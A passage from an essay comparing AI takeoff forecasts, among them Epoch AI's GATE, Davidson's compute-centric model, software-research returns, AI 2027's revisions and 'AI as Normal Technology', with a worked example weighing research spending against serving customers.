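4. The planner divides effective compute between training and inference. More training raises the share of the world's tasks that AI can do.
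5. Dividing the inference compute by the amount needed to match one person gives the number of "digital workers" on each task.
6. Digital workers, people and capital produce more output, and the planner divides it again.

In step 4, AI can do every task once effective training compute reaches about 10^36.5 operations, by default. Progress on new tasks starts roughly a millionfold below that, so each tenfold increase automates about another sixth of them. Software improves according to the equation

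growth rate of software efficiency = θ × S^(−φ) × I^λ

where S is software efficiency, I is spending on software research, φ measures how much harder improvements become as software gets better, λ measures how far extra spending is wasted because researchers duplicate each other's work, and θ fits the equation to recent progress.

In *GATE*, deployment advances AI only by generating money for further development. Customers' data doesn't improve the AI systems, and engineers don't become more skilled by installing them. Epoch AI acknowledges that it left out the supply and quality of data. *GATE* also treats the world as one economy, so it can show whether deployment changes when transformative AI arrives, but not which country reaches it first.

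The economist Ben Golub, who reviewed the model, praised it for distinguishing between hardware improvements, which benefit only newly bought chips, and software improvements, which also benefit every chip already installed. A follower under export controls can therefore use published algorithms to get more out of its old chips.

Using its *GATE* model, Epoch AI found that the world could automate most tasks within two decades even on conservative settings, with economic growth at 2 to 20 times its usual 3 per cent. AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, calculated in *AI Futures Model* (2025) that *GATE*'s median settings give artificial general intelligence in 2034. In its documentation, Epoch AI presents such results as conditional on the model's assumptions, not as its own forecasts.

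The model's investment figures were far above actual spending. Potlogea and Ho (2025), in *AI and explosive growth redux*, reported that the model's planner would have invested $25 trillion in AI in 2025, about 24 per cent of world output. By comparison, the four American companies with the largest budgets planned to spend $650 billion in 2026. The default settings also gave 23 per cent economic growth in 2027, which Potlogea and Ho considered extremely unlikely. When the model allowed for nervous investors and for benefits that AI companies can't capture, investment fell only to about 15 per cent of output. They acknowledged critics' objection that the model leaves out the time technologies take to spread.

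The planner invests so much because it foresees the eventual gain, a large part of the roughly $50 trillion a year that the world pays its workers. It moves money from ordinary capital into computing long before AI produces much. The best-known model with a deployment loop therefore starts with a nearly frontier-first strategy, and broad use repays the investment later.

### Davidson's compute-centred model

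Davidson (2023), in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, asked how long AI would take to go from being able to automate 20 per cent of cognitive tasks to all of them. The main equation is

effective compute in the largest training run = software efficiency × computing per dollar × dollars spent

Davidson's best guess was that the last step needs 10,000 times as much effective compute as the first. If people kept raising investment, effective compute would about triple each year, and crossing the gap would take eight years. In a fuller simulation with more bottlenecks, crossing it took 12 years without any help from AI, and five when AI also helped to do research and produce goods. After allowing for uncertainty in all the inputs, the median was three years, and the median date for full automation was 2043. AI Futures Project has since found that updating the model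 for faster recent progress gives a median in the late 2020s or early 2030s.

Deploying AI cuts the forecast from 12 years to five, but little of that reduction seems to come from growth in the wider economy. In Davidson's example, if AI raises economic growth from 3 to 7 per cent a year, spending on training grows 4 percentage points faster. Effective compute is already growing at a continuous rate of about 115 per cent a year, so 4 more points add little. Most of the reduction must come from AI that designs chips and improves algorithms.

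Customers may matter more at the start. Davidson assumed that investors "wake up" when AI could readily automate about 6 per cent of tasks, and that spending then rises steeply. Either revenue or an impressive demonstration might prompt this change, but Davidson didn't model which one would.

### Returns to software research

Suppose AI does all the software research in a laboratory with a fixed number of chips. When the software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers. But the easiest improvements tend to come first, so the next doubling takes more work. Progress speeds up only if the number of researchers grows faster than the work needed for each doubling.

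Economists measure this with r, the number of times software efficiency doubles when total research effort to date doubles. In *GATE*'s equation, r = λ/φ. If extra researchers don't get in each other's way, each doubling takes

2^(1/r − 1)

times as long as the one before. With an r of 1.25, each doubling takes 87 per cent as long as the last. If the first takes six months, all the later ones together would fit into less than four years, until software reached its physical limits. With an r of 0.8, each takes 19 per cent longer than the last and progress slows. The threshold is exactly 1, which is why forecasters argue so much about small differences in r.

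In 2023 Davidson estimated r at 1.25, using research spending data that his report calls shaky. Forethought, a British research organisation, later built on this work in Davidson and Houlden's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, which combines r with the initial speed-up from automating research, the remaining room for improvement, and the loss from having many researchers work in parallel. Davidson and Houlden gave about a 60 per cent chance that fully automating AI research would compress more than three years of progress into less than one year, and about a 20 per cent chance that it would compress more than ten. They call the model a back-of-the-envelope calculation and put little faith in the exact numbers. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* finds some evidence that r exceeds 1 but describes the data as too weak to settle the question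 without targeted experiments.

Customers contribute nothing to the software loop once the chips are in place. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025), in *Three types of intelligence explosion*, point out that AI could also speed up chip design, and then the construction of chip factories and their supply chains. The loop involving factories and supply chains would spread over many countries and industries, while a software loop would probably concentrate power in one country or company. A diffusion-first country with strong factories would be in a much better position if the software loop stalled.

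### The compute bottleneck

If AI multiplies the researchers but not the chips they need for experiments, most of the new researchers will have to wait. This is Erdil and Barnett's main objection to a software-only explosion. They borrowed economists' estimate of 0.7 for the elasticity of substitution between labour and machines in American manufacturing. Enough extra researchers could make up for any shortage of chips if the elasticity were 1 or more, but not if it is lower.

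With equal weights, both inputs set to 1 today, and an elasticity of 0.7, the formula is

research = (½ × researchers^(−0.43) + ½ × compute^(−0.43))^(−2.33)

Ten times as many researchers on the same chips produce about 2.4 times as much research, and even an unlimited number produce only five times as much. These figures give researchers and compute equal weight, which is the weakest point of my illustration. A smaller weight on compute would raise the fivefold limit but not remove it.

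Erdil and Barnett also noted that AI has had both the fastest growth in experimental compute and the fastest software progress of any field they looked at, with each growing three- to fourfold a year. This is consistent with experiments driving software progress, but it doesn't show how much research would slow without them. They acknowledged that nobody has a good estimate of the elasticity for AI research, and that it might be 1 or higher. AI that chose experiments well could also get more out of each one, which might raise the ceiling.

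The objection is usually an argument against a frontier-first rush, but it also makes customers more important. If research keeps needing more chips, someone has to keep paying for them, whereas a laboratory would eventually need no more revenue if its research could keep accelerating on a fixed stock.

### AI 2027 and its revisions

In April 2025 Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and colleagues at AI Futures Project published the scenario *AI 2027*. In it, a fictional American company, OpenBrain, uses AI to automate programming, then research, and reaches superintelligence, all in 2027. OpenBrain sells products, but its lead comes from using its best models on its own research. A Chinese rival trails by about six months.

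In December 2025 the group replaced the forecasting model behind the scenario. With median settings, the old model predicted a superhuman programmer in January 2027 and the new one in December 2031. The group attributed about two years of the change to smaller gains from partly automated research, in part because it had overlooked diminishing returns. Another year came from counting experiment compute for the first time, a year from slower growth in chips and staff, and a year from other changes. In the old model, each doubling of research speed took about 70 per cent as long as the previous one. In the new one, counting only the effect of better judgement about experiments, each doubling takes 20 per cent longer than the last in the median case, though doublings get shorter in 38 per cent of simulations.

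In AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo's median date for an "automated coder", an AI that a company would rather keep than all its human programmers, moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. By August the group had a simpler way to check such dates. Kokotajlo estimated that AI made programmers twice as fast, that the speed-up minus 1 doubled every five months, and that an automated coder would correspond to a speed-up of 20. Under these estimates, the speed-up minus 1 must rise from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and gives May 2028.

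The group also extrapolated the leading developer's revenue, but only as a sign of how capable its AI models are. Compute comes from a separate forecast, so revenue doesn't buy chips in the group's model. Customers' data have no separate effect either, because the group assumed that progress in data keeps pace with progress in algorithms. Kokotajlo suggested that learning from a fleet of deployed AI agents might make up for how much data models need, but the group hasn't put a number on this data channel.

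METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as before. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculated from AI's contribution to that speed-up that real progress was five months ahead of the scenario in *AI 2027*. They all now expected an AI system capable of replacing a company's entire human research staff in 2027, unless someone deliberately slowed development. Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had previously given this a 50 per cent chance of happening before 2029.

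A forecast that moves back five years and then forward again within a year and a half should have wide error bars. The direction of the latest change still matters because it followed a measurement of research speed, not a new theory. Other comparisons with the scenario are less dramatic. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, found that the quantities they could check had moved at about 65 per cent of the predicted pace, an estimate they raised to about 75 per cent in July. The scenario had China merging its AI companies into one national effort by mid-2026, which had not happened, but China's lag of about seven months was close to the predicted six.

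### Limits on the speed of adoption

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, think both kinds of model forecast change that is too fast. Their April 2025 essay, "AI as Normal Technology", distinguished between improving AI methods, building useful products and adopting them. They expected adoption to take decades, as it did when factories reorganised around electric motors, because it depends on how quickly people, companies and laws change. They cited a survey in which 40 per cent of American adults had used generative AI, but this use made up only 0.5 to 3.5 per cent of working hours.

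In their account, using AI helps improve it, but slowly. A company learns where a product fails by using it in real conditions, and where mistakes are dangerous, it can expand use only as the product proves reliable. Self-driving cars are their main example. They also doubt that AI can learn everything about medicine or business without experiments on real people and organisations, which take time however capable the model is.

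Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who wrote *AI as Normal Technology*, have since clarified that a "normal" technology can be as important as electricity. In November 2025 they published a joint statement in the magazine Asterisk with several people behind *AI 2027*. Both sides agreed that AI would remain a normal technology until it could do nearly everything people do, that AI with that ability would not be normal if it arrived soon, and that wider diffusion is generally good. They still disagreed about how soon such AI would arrive.

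| Forecast | What use contributes | Main assumption | Date or speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erdil and Barnett | A larger economy that invests more | Research needs skills as broad as other work does | Several years to decades |
| *GATE* | Output that buys chips and research | Enough compute automates any task | 2034 with median settings |
| Davidson | Perhaps a signal that wakes investors | The last step needs 10,000 times more effective compute | Three years from 20 to 100 per cent of tasks |
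| Davidson and Houlden | Nothing | r is probably above 1 | Over three years' progress in under one (60 per cent) |
| Lifland and colleagues | A sign of capability | AI's speed-up of research continues | Full replacement of researchers in 2027 |
| Narayanan and Kapoor | Experience, gained slowly | Organisations adapt slowly | Decades |

### Ten billion dollars, spent two ways

Suppose a developer has $30 billion a year of research compute and expects four times as much next year, which is roughly Anthropic's position. The developer receives an extra $10 billion.

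If the developer spends the money on research, its research compute rises by a third. Under the formula with an elasticity of 0.7, research goes about 15 per cent faster, and after a year the developer is 1.8 months ahead of where it would have been. The research models end the comparison there because they assume that serving customers would have gained the developer nothing.

Now suppose it serves customers instead, and they produce an extra $30 billion of output and pay the developer $20 billion. If only the growth in output counted, as in *GATE*, about $7 billion would go back into AI at the planner's 24 per cent share, and about $0.2 billion at the share of world output that the four American companies actually planned to spend. The developer, however, can put all $20 billion of its sales into research the following year, bringing its research budget to $120 billion.

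| Use of the $10 billion | Extra research compute | Research speed | Progress gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research now | $10bn on top of $30bn | +15% | 1.8 months |
| Customers who pay $2 per dollar of serving cost | $20bn on top of $120bn | +8% | 0.9 months |
| Customers who pay $4 | $40bn on top of $120bn | +15% | 1.8 months |
| Customers who pay $6.80 | $68bn on top of $120bn | +24% | 2.9 months |

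The two uses break even when revenue per dollar of serving cost equals the factor by which the research budget grows in a year, which is four in this case. Anthropic earned $6.80 per dollar of serving cost in the first half of 2026, so serving customers comes out ahead on its average figures. Its next customers would probably pay less than the average one, because otherwise the company would have good reason to move more chips from research to sales.

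Faster growth at the frontier makes serving customers less attractive. If research budgets doubled each year, customers would need to pay only $2 per dollar of serving cost, and a diffusion-first developer could more easily fund its research from revenue. Compute spending has grown about fourfold a year at Anthropic and about threefold at OpenAI. Keeping up with that growth requires a higher markup, which is hard to charge customers who expect cheap or free models.

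The developer must also be able to buy chips with the revenue. If it can't get more, as Moonshot couldn't in July, every row of the table except the first is zero.

The time left can also reverse the result. If Lifland and colleagues are right about 2027, much of the revenue from customers would arrive after AI had taken over the research. If Erdil is right about 30 years, a developer could earn and reinvest that revenue many times. The evidence from 2026 favours the shorter horizon for AI research in particular, though the models' poor results in Epoch AI's October test cast doubt on whether AI can yet choose research directions.

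Erdil and Barnett's order of events looks less likely than it did in 2025. Anthropic estimates that AI led about a quarter of the company's own research work in August 2026. Davidson calculated that automating a fifth of the world's cognitive work would be worth about $10 trillion a year, while Anthropic's sales were running at about $68 billion a year. Customers gain more than they pay, but not nearly enough to close that gap. Erdil and Barnett were right in their narrower prediction that AI companies would earn more from ordinary office work than from scientific genius, and programming for businesses has paid for much of the frontier.

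Nobody has yet run the most important test of r, which is to measure what AI researchers would achieve on a fixed stock of chips. METR measured a doubling of speed, but at a company whose compute was also growing rapidly.
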